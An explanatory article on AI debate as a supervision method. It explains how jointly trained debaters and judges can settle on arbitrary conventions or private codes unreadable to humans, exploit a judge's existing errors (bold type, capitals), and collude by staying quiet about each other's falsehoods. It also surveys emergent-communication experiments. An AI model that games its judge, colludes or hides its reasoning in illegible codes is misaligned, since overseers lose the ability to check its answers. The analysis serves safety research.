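# Arbitrary conventions and language drift between jointly trained judges and debaters

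## Debate, learned judges and what it means to train them together

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training reinforces whatever the winner did. The hope is that a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still tell which side argued better. In practice the judge is often another AI system that can also learn. The debaters and the judge may then adapt to each other and settle on a shared code or rule of judging that earns high reward but has little to do with the truth or is unreadable to humans.

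### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the basic game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer (they may give the same one). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to pick the agent who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. After training, users need only the opening answer, since the purpose of the debate is to produce the training signal.

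Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human does not have to hear every consideration for and against each place, because the two agents narrow the debate to the one point that decides the answer. This depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical matter for each setting.

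They also offered a mathematical analogy in which the human is replaced by a procedure H that outputs true or false and is fast, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. If a single agent supplies an argument x for H to check, the pair can settle questions q of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some argument exists that passes the check. These questions make up the complexity class NP. Adding an opponent changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument exists that passes whatever the opponent replies. If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, debate reaches PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a judge H under which optimal play gives the right answer. H therefore suits the problem from the start and stays fixed while the agents look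 for their best moves, but neither condition is guaranteed when the judge is still learning.

### Training, and why a model takes the judge's place

Debate training normally uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output and receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In self-play, one model argues both sides, and each improvement on one side gives the other a harder opponent.

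Ideally, such training settles at an equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hoped that at every equilibrium of debate, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They were less sure that training would stay there. Agents might become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose for a while to an agent that had gone back to lying.

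Debate is for tasks that lack ground-truth labels, which are answers known to be correct from a source outside the game, such as the answer key to a maths problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that anyone who had such labels would train on them directly.

Debates without an answer key need a judge, and human judges are slow and expensive. The 2018 proposal therefore suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. This model could be weaker than the debaters, on the assumption that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The pressure to use model judges has grown since. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the paper of the same name, note that a single attempt at a long task can now run to millions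 of tokens, the word-pieces that language models read and write. They expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. That division of labour is sensible, but it leaves few human readers to notice if the arguments stop making sense.

### What the judge learns from

An arguer is any model trained to convince a judge. In joint training, the weights of the arguer and the judge change in response to each other. Whether and how this is dangerous depends largely on where the judge's standards come from.

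| The judge learns from | Does it change while the arguers train? | Failure this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen judge) | No | Arguers exploit errors that the judge already has |
| Human verdicts | Only if people keep judging fresh debates | The judge copies human mistakes, and arguers exploit the gaps between model and human |
| Ground-truth labels | Yes | Arguer and judge share a code that gives right answers but that no human can read |
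| Its own or other models' verdicts | Yes | Arguer and judge settle on a rule that tracks no truth |

In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, one model acts as both a solver, which writes solutions to maths problems, and a critic of those solutions. The judge is a weaker model with frozen weights, which votes eight times on whether a solution is right. If a share r of the votes favours the solution, the solver receives a reward of r and the critic receives 1 − r. The experimenters had labels but used them only to measure accuracy. Because the judge never adapts, the solver and critic cannot develop a new code with it, but they can still find its weak spots. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find such weak spots unless something in the training prevents it.

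A judge that has learned from people is also often frozen before the debates begin. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a progress report on debate training, assumes that developers have already tuned the judge to agree with people on a small set of transcripts, and then treats it as fixed. Training becomes joint only if people keep judging new debates and the judge keeps learning from their verdicts. These human verdicts then serve as an anchor, something outside the game that ties words or verdicts to human usage or to fact.

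Human verdicts are an imperfect anchor. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a bias that Irving and colleagues listed among their worries. Even rare mistakes may do more harm than one would expect. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe that most earlier theory assumes the debaters already know the judge. In their own model, the debaters must work out the judge's standard from its verdicts, one question at a time, and never see the true answers. They construct problems where the best learner makes only d mistakes under a faultless judge, but where k wrong verdicts make every learner's mistakes grow in proportion to d × k. In ordinary online prediction, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels add about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. The judge in this model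 has a fixed standard that it occasionally misapplies, so the result does not cover joint training.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* gives the clearest plan for joint training on ground-truth labels. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question about a passage that the judge cannot see. Reinforcement learning rewards the debaters for moving the judge's confidence towards their assigned answers, while supervised training teaches the judge to output the correct answer after reading both arguments. The plan imposes no structure on the debate. Norms are supposed to emerge as the debaters learn what convinces the judge and the judge learns which norms lead it to accurate verdicts. The labels train the judge to be accurate, but nothing in the process requires norms that a person would recognise.

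A judge can also learn from model-generated verdicts. If those come from a separate, fixed model, the judge inherits that model's errors. If they come from the judge itself, or from copies that learn alongside it, nothing outside the game corrects a bad rule once every participant follows it. Adding a debate before the verdict may improve the verdicts, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on code and logic problems, it helped only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was on its own.

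### Conventions and drift

The standard philosophical account of how arbitrary rules persist is David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people can match their actions for mutual benefit in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his full definition. A regularity R in a group's behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to R, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and all have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do. Finally, there must be another regularity R′, incompatible with R, that everyone would prefer everyone to conform to if at least all but one did. Lewis added that all of this must be common knowledge in the group, meaning that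 everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Driving on the right is the usual example of an arbitrary convention. Each driver keeps right because the others do, but everyone would have been "just as well off" driving on the left, in the words of Lewis's own abstract in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*. The rule is arbitrary only in that sense, because a driver has excellent reasons to obey it once it is in place.

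Neural networks do not satisfy every clause, and two of them probably do not share common knowledge of anything. But philosophers have questioned the common-knowledge requirement for people too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Tyler Burge's argument that participants need not even know that an alternative exists. A society that believes its language is the only possible one still speaks by convention. A looser definition applies to machines as well, in which an arbitrary convention is a shared rule or code that persists because each side expects it of the other, though another would have worked as well. For a trained model, "expects" can mean only that its weights have adjusted to what its partner usually does.

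Debaters are opponents, but each can coordinate with the judge. An honest debater and a judge rewarded for accuracy both gain if the judge reads the debater correctly, much like the sender and receiver in Lewis's signalling game, where either of two signals can carry either meaning. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a person can also hold a convention with her later self, as when she tips over a medicine bottle to record that she has taken her pill. A model that argues in one role and judges in another is in a similar position, except that its roles may have opposed rewards.

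Language drift is the departure of a model's words from human grammar or meaning while the model trains for a task reward. A debater's sentences might shrink into fragments, or "clearly" might come to mean "I checked this twice". Drift is a change in the text, whereas a convention explains why a usage persists. Either can occur alone. A debater's language can drift when a frozen judge doesn't penalize the change, and a judge can apply an arbitrary rule to arguments written in flawless English.

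### Three failures that look alike from outside

The arguer's reward rises in all three cases below. The cases differ in whether the verdicts remain true, whether a person can follow the argument, and whether the judge had to change.

If a judge learns from ground-truth labels and a single arguer is rewarded when the judge reaches the right verdict, the arguer could come to open with one particular word whenever its answer is correct, and the judge could learn to look for that word. With this illegible code, the verdicts would be accurate, but a human reader would find nothing in the argument to support them. In a two-sided debate, the dishonest side would immediately copy such a simple signal, so only a code that was harder to fake could survive. Even an accurate code doesn't help people who need to check the reasoning, and it may not stay accurate once there are no more labels to train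 on.

Suppose the judge learns from the verdicts of its own copies, and all of them slightly favour whichever side cites more figures. Debaters start citing more figures, the side with more figures wins, and the next round of training reinforces the preference. Any reader could follow the transcripts, and an attentive one could probably state the rule, but the rule has no connection with who is right. The judges would agree closely throughout, so only a comparison with outside facts would expose the problem.

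In judge exploitation, the arguer wins through errors the judge already made before training began, so the two need no new agreement. For example, the critics that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe used bold type and capital letters to press their case. Cross-play, which pairs an arguer with a judge it never trained with, is a partial test. If the arguer's success collapses, it depended on its old partner, but the cause could be either a private code or a quirk of that judge. Testing the arguer on a copy of the judge saved before joint training would help separate the two. If the same arguments fool that copy, the weakness existed before joint training. The distinction is not always sharp, because joint training can turn a small existing bias into a convention.

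### The MNIST experiment and its warning

The only machine-learning experiment in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and involved no language. Two players see an image that the judge cannot see. One names the true digit and the other names a false one, and they take turns revealing single nonzero pixels, four or six in total. The judge, a small neural network, then picks whichever of the two digits it scores higher based on those pixels.

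The experimenters trained this judge on randomly chosen pixels and kept it fixed during the game. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. When the players chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit beforehand, the honest player won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. A search program chose the moves, rather than trained models, and it simulated 10,000 continuations each time with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore approximates very strong play against a frozen judge and does not show which strategies players would learn through training.

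Even in this small game, successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and a 5 easily passed for an 8. Irving and colleagues thought the rules probably caused this, because an honest player could reveal only nonzero pixels and so could not point to an empty place where an 8 would have a stroke.

They also explained why they had not trained the judge alongside the players. Joint training, they wrote, would be "particularly bad as a test of debate", because it assumes knowledge of the truth at game time, which debate is supposed to do without. The judge had also learned from labels, but only before the game, and never on pixels that players had picked to persuade it. To keep learning during the game, it would need someone to supply the correct digit for each disputed image. Its accuracy could then come from those corrections, so a high score would no longer show that argument alone had led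 an uninformed judge to the truth.

Their stated objection is about labels, but the same set-up would also allow the debaters and judge to develop a code. A pixel near the left edge might come to stand for one digit and a pixel near the top for another, and a judge that kept receiving the answers could learn to read the pixels' positions rather than the digits' shapes.

The objection weakens if the judge learns on questions with known answers and then has to judge without them. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposed a test of this as a next step. Experimenters would train the debater and judge together on labelled tasks, freeze the judge, and continue training the debater on a new task, using that task's answers only to check the judge's verdicts. A judge that had learned to weigh evidence should still judge accurately on the new task, but one that had mostly learned the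 debater's habits might not, particularly as the debater kept changing.

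## Why theory allows many equally good codes

When a debater and a judge learn together, their reward depends on what their messages achieve, and many different sets of messages would usually achieve the same thing. The simplest model of this problem is the signalling game from Lewis's *Convention*. The game has no opponent and no human language, so it is only a distant analogue of debate training, but it shows why reward alone cannot pick out the code that people happen to understand.

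### The signalling game

A sender sees either rain or sun, which are equally likely. It sends message A or message B to a receiver who cannot see the weather, and the receiver takes either an umbrella or a sun hat. Both players earn 1 if the choice suits the weather and 0 if it doesn't. The choice of message does not itself affect the payoffs, and neither message has a meaning at the start.

The sender can follow four rules (A for rain and B for sun, the reverse, always A, or always B). The receiver also has four, which makes sixteen combinations. Two always earn 1, one using A for rain and the other using B. Two others always earn 0 because the receiver reads the sender's code backwards. The remaining twelve earn ½ on average because either the sender never varies its message or the receiver never varies its choice.

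Both perfect codes are equilibria, because a player who switched to the other code alone would cut its reward from 1 to 0. Four of the poor combinations are equilibria too. In these, the sender always sends the same message, the receiver always makes the same choice, and neither can raise the reward by changing alone. Joint training could therefore settle on either perfect code or on no communication.

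The number of perfect codes grows quickly with the number of states. With n states and n messages, the sender can choose any of n messages for the first state, any of the remaining n − 1 for the second, and so on, which gives n! codes. Three states allow 6 codes, and ten allow 3,628,800. Having more messages than states increases the number further. For example, a sender with a vocabulary of 1,000 words can assign different words to two states in 999,000 ways.

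Chance differences in the starting weights determine which of the two codes for rain and sun training produces. Let p be the probability that the sender sends A when it rains, and q the probability that it sends A when the sun shines. Let s be the probability that the receiver takes the umbrella after A, and t the probability that it does so after B. The average reward is then ½ + ½(p − q)(s − t). Swapping A and B flips the sign of both differences and leaves the reward unchanged. If all four probabilities start near ½ and training follows the slope of the reward with the same step size for sender and receiver, the sign of (p − q) + (s − t) at the start decides the code. Starting values of p − q = 0.02 and s − t = 0.01 lead to A for rain, while −0.02 and 0.01 lead to B for rain.

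In current research the sender and receiver are neural networks, and a message is a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (2024) explains that they still have to agree on a common language to solve the game. Unlike these networks, language models have already learned from human text, so they start with a strong bias towards human meanings, but the game gives no extra reward for keeping them.

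### What a prover and a verifier must achieve

Work on prover-verifier games calls the arguer a prover and the judge a verifier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define what it takes for a verifier to check a prover's work reliably. Let x be a problem with one known right answer, and let z be a written solution that ends in a final answer. The solution counts as correct if the final answer is right, whatever the working above it looks like. The verifier v gives each solution a score v(x, z) from 0 to 1. The two conditions are:

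- **Completeness:** for every problem x, the helpful prover h writes a correct solution, and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover s from the same family as h, if s(x) is incorrect, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

The verifier has to resist only provers from the same family, meaning models of similar size and training, because people would be using those models' answers.

Kirchner and colleagues connect these conditions to a game in which the prover has two roles, a helpful one where it should write correct solutions and a sneaky one where it should write incorrect ones. The prover always earns more for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it earns more for those the verifier scores higher. The verifier loses reward whenever its score differs from the solution's actual correctness. The verifier first commits to a scoring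 method, and the prover then finds its best response. If the verifier has chosen the best scoring method given that response, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

The theorem states that such an equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. If both hold, the verifier makes no errors and the prover cannot do better in either role. In the other direction, if some wrong solution could score above 0, the sneaky prover would switch to it, and the verifier would then be making an error. If the helpful prover answered a problem wrongly, it would gain by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier gave a correct helpful solution less than full marks, it would lose reward.

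The proof assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, that each problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that some verifier can avoid all errors. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models produce varying outputs and can follow only some of these rules, and that nothing guarantees that training will find the equilibrium.

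### Recoding the solutions

Both conditions concern only scores and final answers, so they do not require that a person could follow the working. It follows that any perfect pair of prover and verifier has many equally perfect counterparts whose solutions are illegible, though Kirchner and colleagues do not derive this. Let φ be a one-to-one recoding of the set of solutions onto itself that does not change any final answer. Suppose h and v satisfy both conditions. Let the prover write φ(h(x)) instead of h(x), and let the verifier decode each solution before scoring it, so its new score is v′(x, z) = v(x, φ⁻¹(z)).

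Completeness still holds, because the recoded solution has the same right answer and v′(x, φ(h(x))) = v(x, h(x)) = 1. For soundness, suppose a prover s′ writes an incorrect solution to x. The decoded solution φ⁻¹(s′(x)) has the same wrong answer, and some prover in the original game could have written it, because the theorem allows every rule from problems to solutions. The original verifier therefore scored it 0, so v′(x, s′(x)) = 0 too. Since both conditions hold, the new pair is an equilibrium by the theorem, and every player gets the same reward as before.

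In one problem from Kirchner and colleagues' paper, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. A readable solution is "3 × 3 = 9, 5 × 9 = 45", with the answer 45. Let φ replace each digit d in the working with 9 − d. The working becomes "6 × 6 = 0, 4 × 0 = 54", the answer is still 45, and the recoded verifier accepts it. A faulty solution, "3 × 3 = 6, 5 × 6 = 30" with the answer 30, becomes "6 × 6 = 3, 4 × 3 = 69", and the verifier rejects it. The verifier is still checking real arithmetic, but the working looks like nonsense to a person. If k different solutions share a final answer, there are k! ways to rearrange them like this.

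Kirchner and colleagues note that their definition may not capture everything people want from legibility. The recoding shows how large the gap can be, but not that training is likely to produce such a code. Recoding earns no extra reward, and if only the prover changed, its verifier would stop accepting its solutions, so the two would have to change together. The code must also be simple enough for both to use. A small verifier could learn to undo a swap of digits but could not break strong encryption. Developers often also add a KL penalty, which reduces reward more as a model's outputs move further from those of a reference model. But where different codes earn equal reward, even a slight pressure from elsewhere, such as a limit on length, could determine how the language changes.

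A verifier that can solve the problem itself leaves even more freedom, because it can compare the final answer with its own and skip the working. "The moon is full, so the answer is 45" would then get full marks, and both conditions would hold. Kirchner and colleagues therefore assume a verifier too weak to produce a solution without the prover's help. The working then serves a purpose, but the recoding argument still applies to it.

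### How the order of play matters

The theorem depends on the verifier moving first. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already compared different orders of play in a simpler game. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and wants to be right, while the prover always argues for "yes". Their interests therefore coincide when the true answer is yes and conflict when it is no. Each player chooses a strategy, which for a neural network means its weights. Varying who chooses first and when the players see the problem gives eight possible orders, which fall into four groups.

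| When the players choose their strategies | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, before it sees the problem (two orders) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, before they see the problem (one order) | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover first, then verifier, both before they see the problem (one order) | No | No | The prover reveals nothing useful |
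| Verifier after it sees the problem (four orders) | No | No | The verifier fits its strategy to that one problem |

In the last group, the verifier can adopt a strategy of always giving the answer to the current problem. This strategy needs no argument and does not work on other problems.

The game also fails when the prover goes first, because the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. The prover's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose that half the true answers are yes and that the verifier responds to the prover's strategy with well-calibrated probabilities. If the messages carry no information, the verifier assigns 0.5 every time and the prover's loss is about 0.69. If the messages allow the verifier to assign 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, the average loss rises to about 1.20. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone",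 after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot find out what is true.

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck like the sender and receiver who never communicate. The verifier ignores the prover, so the prover gains nothing by offering good proofs, and while the prover offers nothing useful, the verifier loses nothing by ignoring it. A verifier that commits to its strategy first can avoid this by adopting a good way of checking proofs and relying on the prover to supply them.

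The first mover also decides which code the pair will use. One of Anil and colleagues' tasks is to say whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier looks at that spot and accepts only if the plus is there. The code would work equally well if both players put the vertical coordinate first or counted from the opposite corner. A verifier that commits to the ordinary convention obliges the prover to use it too, but the theory gives no reason to prefer that convention. In joint training, each player keeps adjusting to the other, so it may be hard to tell which one is leading.

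### What an opponent removes

Now suppose that two debaters argue before the judge instead of one, with one defending the truth and the other a falsehood, and that the judge is learning from ground-truth labels. Early in training, the honest debater happens to write a star in 90% of debates, while the liar does so in 10%. Exactly one of them writes the star in 82% of debates, and in those debates the writer is honest about 99% of the time. The judge could be right 90% of the time without reading the arguments, by trusting the star when only one debater writes it and guessing otherwise.

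But either debater can write stars, and the liar soon learns to write them too. Once it also does so in 90% of debates, a star on one side only is equally likely to come from either debater. The judge then learns from further labels to ignore it. The same holds for any message the judge can't check. If the liar chooses such messages in the same way as the honest debater, the judge can't do better than chance by reading them.

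Surveys of learned communication support this reasoning. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that sending a message does not directly change anyone's payoff, commits the speaker to nothing and cannot be verified, which does no harm as long as the players' interests align. A later survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), concludes that meaningful communication might emerge in cooperative settings but not in fully competitive or manipulative ones. Debate falls between these because the honest debater and an accurate judge want the same verdict, while the dishonest debater wants the opposite.

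Competition helps only if the rival can send the same messages to the same judge. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes research by Liang and colleagues in which competition between teams improved the agents' communication. In that setup, teammates can still share a code that their rivals never learn to imitate.

A message stays informative if a liar cannot send it. Anil and colleagues analyse a toy problem in which the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and always wants the verifier to say 1, but cannot send the token "1" when it has seen a 0. If the prover sends that token whenever it can, a verifier that says 1 only when it receives the token is always right. Quotations that a judge can look up may work similarly in debate, since a liar cannot quote a sentence that isn't in the text.

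This protection has two gaps. First, it applies only once training has converged. Before then, the honest debater may adopt a new mark each time the liar copies the old one, so the judge always relies on some temporary signal. The larger gap is that having an opponent doesn't stop the debaters and judge from recoding the whole debate. If both debaters swap digits and the judge learns to swap them back, each side's chance of winning is unchanged. The liar can use this private language too, but that gives neither debater a reason to abandon it. Zero-sum reward therefore discourages easily copied marks that mean "I am the honest one", but it doesn't keep the debate legible.

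The general theory of debate also assumes a fixed judge, whereas joint training changes the judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, rely on the fact that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. They treat the judge as part of the rules and advise against modelling it as a player. With a fixed judge, the debaters therefore don't have the sender and receiver's problem, where one equilibrium can give a payoff of 1 and another ½. A judge with its own reward is a third player, so the guarantee for two-player games no longer applies.

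Debaters also learn the rule the judge actually applies, which may differ from its instructions. Suppose the first speaker chooses its answer and the second must defend a different one. A capable first speaker will usually take the true answer, so a judge trained for accuracy has good reason to trust whoever speaks first. The first speaker then has little need to support its claims, and the judge gives less weight to objections. Eventually, first speakers can benefit from lying. A judge that still receives labels will learn from its mistakes to be more sceptical, but without labels it may never do so.

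### Shared rewards and collusion

The argument about copied marks depends on the debaters having opposed interests. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents whenever both are honest, but concluded that this would make things worse. Nobody can specify honesty in advance, so the agents could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all false. Kovařík and Carey describe this collusion as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They suggest it could arise if both debaters gain when both answers look good, or if both lose when a debate is inconclusive.

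Suppose two debaters have each given a false answer, and each can either expose the other or keep quiet. Both earn 1 if the judge approves both answers, but a debater who exposes the other earns ½ and leaves the other with nothing. If both keep quiet, neither gains by speaking up. Under zero-sum reward, exposing the opponent always improves a debater's position, so they would not both stay quiet. Shared reward also makes free marks useful again, because a star could come to mean "leave this claim alone".

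Zero-sum reward holds up better over repeated debates. Irving and colleagues argue that letting agents remember earlier debates would not change optimal play, because no equilibrium across many rounds beats treating each round separately. But the reward must remain zero-sum in practice, and they also imagine an agent breaking into the debate software and changing it so that both sides win every time.

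### Judges rewarded for agreement

Judges can collude in a similar way by accident. When trusted labels are missing, developers might reward two judges for reaching the same verdict. Kirchner and colleagues mention consistency as one signal a verifier could use in that case.

Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of debates and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree 68% of the time. Two judges who always favour the first speaker agree 100% of the time, but they are right only 50% of the time if the honest debater speaks first in half of the debates. If judges are rewarded for agreeing, this less accurate pair gets about 47% more reward.

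Rewarding judges for agreeing with each other also gives them little incentive to become more accurate. If one judge became perfect while the other stayed at 80% accuracy, they would agree in 80% of debates, but they would agree in every debate if the first judge learned to make the same mistakes as the second.

Two judges rewarded only for agreement earn the same whether they are both perfect, share a rule that is right 80% of the time, or always back the first speaker. This reward does not actively favour false verdicts, but adding some labels would help favour accurate ones. If accuracy counts for a share w of the reward and agreement for the rest, two judges who are each right 80% of the time but err independently earn 0.8w + 0.68(1 − w), while the first-speaker judges earn 0.5w + (1 − w). The independent judges therefore earn more only if w is above about 0.52. Two judges who share the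 80% rule earn more than the first-speaker pair whenever w is above zero.

Careful judges would not necessarily adopt the first-speaker rule. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree 68% of the time, and this falls to 50% if only one of them adopts the rule. The rule raises agreement only if both judges adopt it together, which is more likely if they are copies of one model.

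Arbitrary conventions can arise more easily on hard questions. Suppose that two judges are always right on the same 60% of debates and guess independently on the rest. Each is right 80% of the time, and they agree 80% of the time. If they start to settle the hard cases in favour of the first speaker, they agree 100% of the time and are still right 80% of the time, so even checking every verdict against the correct answer would show no loss of accuracy. Accuracy falls only once the debaters learn the rule, because a first speaker with a false answer can then win by making an easy question look hard.

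Kovařík and Carey propose reversing the order of the speakers as a check. If this changes the debaters' payoffs substantially, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The check would catch judges who always favour the first speaker, since they would reverse every verdict, but it would miss judges who favour the side with more figures. Failing the check doesn't prove that the judges share a convention, because Kovařík and Carey also construct questions on which a judge who weighs every piece of evidence correctly still switches to the opposite answer each time someone speaks.

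## Experiments in which a speaker and a listener learn together

Many codes can earn the same reward in theory, but theory does not predict which one training will produce. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers studied this with pairs of small neural networks, a speaker that sends messages and a listener that acts on them. Both usually learn, and both usually receive the same reward when the listener acts correctly. Much of the current concern about language drift comes from these experiments, although they are only analogues of debate because no opponent argues the other side.

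### Codes invented from nothing

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) designed a question-and-answer game for two networks that start without any language. The game uses 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The answerer sees one object. The questioner cannot see the object but knows which two attributes it has to report, such as colour and then shape. They exchange single symbols for two rounds, starting with the questioner, who then guesses the two attributes. Both networks receive a reward of 1 if both attributes are right and −10 otherwise. The networks trained on 80% of the objects, which left about 13 for testing.

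| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Does the answerer remember the first round? | Right on training objects | Right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When the questioner and answerer had 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It used its two turns to send a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. The pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both stood for a red, filled triangle. A new object had no assigned pair, so the questioner usually guessed wrong.

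Kottur and colleagues then allowed the questioner 3 symbols, enough for one per attribute, and the answerer 12, enough for one per value. The networks did not use the symbols this way, as a person probably would. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed, and its second had no consistent use. The answerer had 144 pairs of symbols for only 16 combinations of values. It assigned pairs to whole combinations, so no single symbol meant "blue".

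The third setting produced a compositional code, in which each symbol contributes its own part of the message. The answerer had only 4 symbols, and the experimenters wiped its memory between rounds so that it could not tell the first round from the second. The questioner learned to send X to ask about colour, Y for shape and Z for style. The answer 1 meant blue after X and triangle after Y. The experimenters changed the vocabulary and the memory at the same time, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Even this code resembles human language only in its structure. A person would still need a table to read it, and X could just as well have meant shape.

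The networks earned perfect rewards during training in all three settings. Kottur and colleagues concluded that a compositional language is one of several optimal solutions, and that networks tend to learn a different one unless something forces them towards compositionality.

### Successful communication about noise

The codebook failed when tested on new objects, but other private codes can pass such a test. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) re-created an earlier game in which a speaker and a listener see the same two photographs, each of a different kind of object. The speaker knows which photograph is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The listener sees the photographs in random order and has to pick the target. The photographs covered 463 kinds of object, and the speaker and listener networks received each one as a list of 4,096 numbers from an image-recognition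 network.

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested whether the pair had developed symbols for things like beavers and telephones by replacing the photographs with lists of random numbers. The listener still picked the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In another version, the listener saw different photographs from the speaker's, but of the same two kinds of object, so that details of a particular picture would be less useful. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded, compared with 96 in the original game. The best pair from this version scored 83% on new photographs of the type it had trained on and 87% on noise.

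When the experimenters swapped the target in a pair of noise inputs, the speaker's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. The symbols therefore seem to express a comparison, perhaps which of the two inputs has more of some numerical feature. In the original game, the speaker's and listener's similarity scores for pairs of images came to correlate at 0.98. But their scores correlated at only 0.33 with those of the image-recognition network, which had learned to sort images by the objects in them. For example, two images of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in that network but −0.27 in the speaker, while images of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the network and 0.94 in the speaker.

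*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argues that this should not be very surprising, since agents can win such games by converting low-level image content, perhaps even pixels, into a short code. The agents use the symbols consistently, and in that sense the symbols have meaning, but they refer to numerical features that people would not notice. Nothing in the reward favors symbols for things people would recognize, such as beavers.

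A judge might similarly remain accurate on new questions because it responds to a regular feature of honest debaters' text that is unrelated to their reasons. One equivalent of the noise test would be to scramble the arguments' content and check whether the judge still picks the right side.

### When the speaker already knows a language

Language-model debaters would begin with human language, so experiments that start from human text are a closer analogue. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained networks to imitate 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls, and then rewarded them for getting good deals. In the second stage they updated only one of the two negotiators, because updating both had made the language diverge from human language. They mention this in passing and didn't test it in a controlled comparison, but it is relevant to debate because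 the negotiators' interests partly conflicted. Each wanted the more valuable items, but both scored zero if they failed to agree.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game to measure the divergence directly. A speaker translates a French sentence into English, and a listener translates that English into German. Each network had first learned its own translation task from TED talks. The game then used captions for 30,000 images, with each caption in all three languages.

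The speaker learns by reinforcement learning, with reward log p(German reference | English message), where p is the probability that the listener assigns to the correct German sentence after reading the message. If this probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward rises from about −4.6 to −2.3. Meanwhile, the listener learns from the correct German sentences to translate whatever the speaker sends. The experimenters used the correct English captions only to measure drift, not for this training.

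The experimenters scored translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. A falling English score means the language is drifting, and a rising German score means the pair is getting better at its task. They also capped each English message at the length of the French sentence, because the speaker otherwise tended to repeat the same word over and over.

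| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener learns, speaker fixed | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with visual grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both learn, with a language model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with that language model and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
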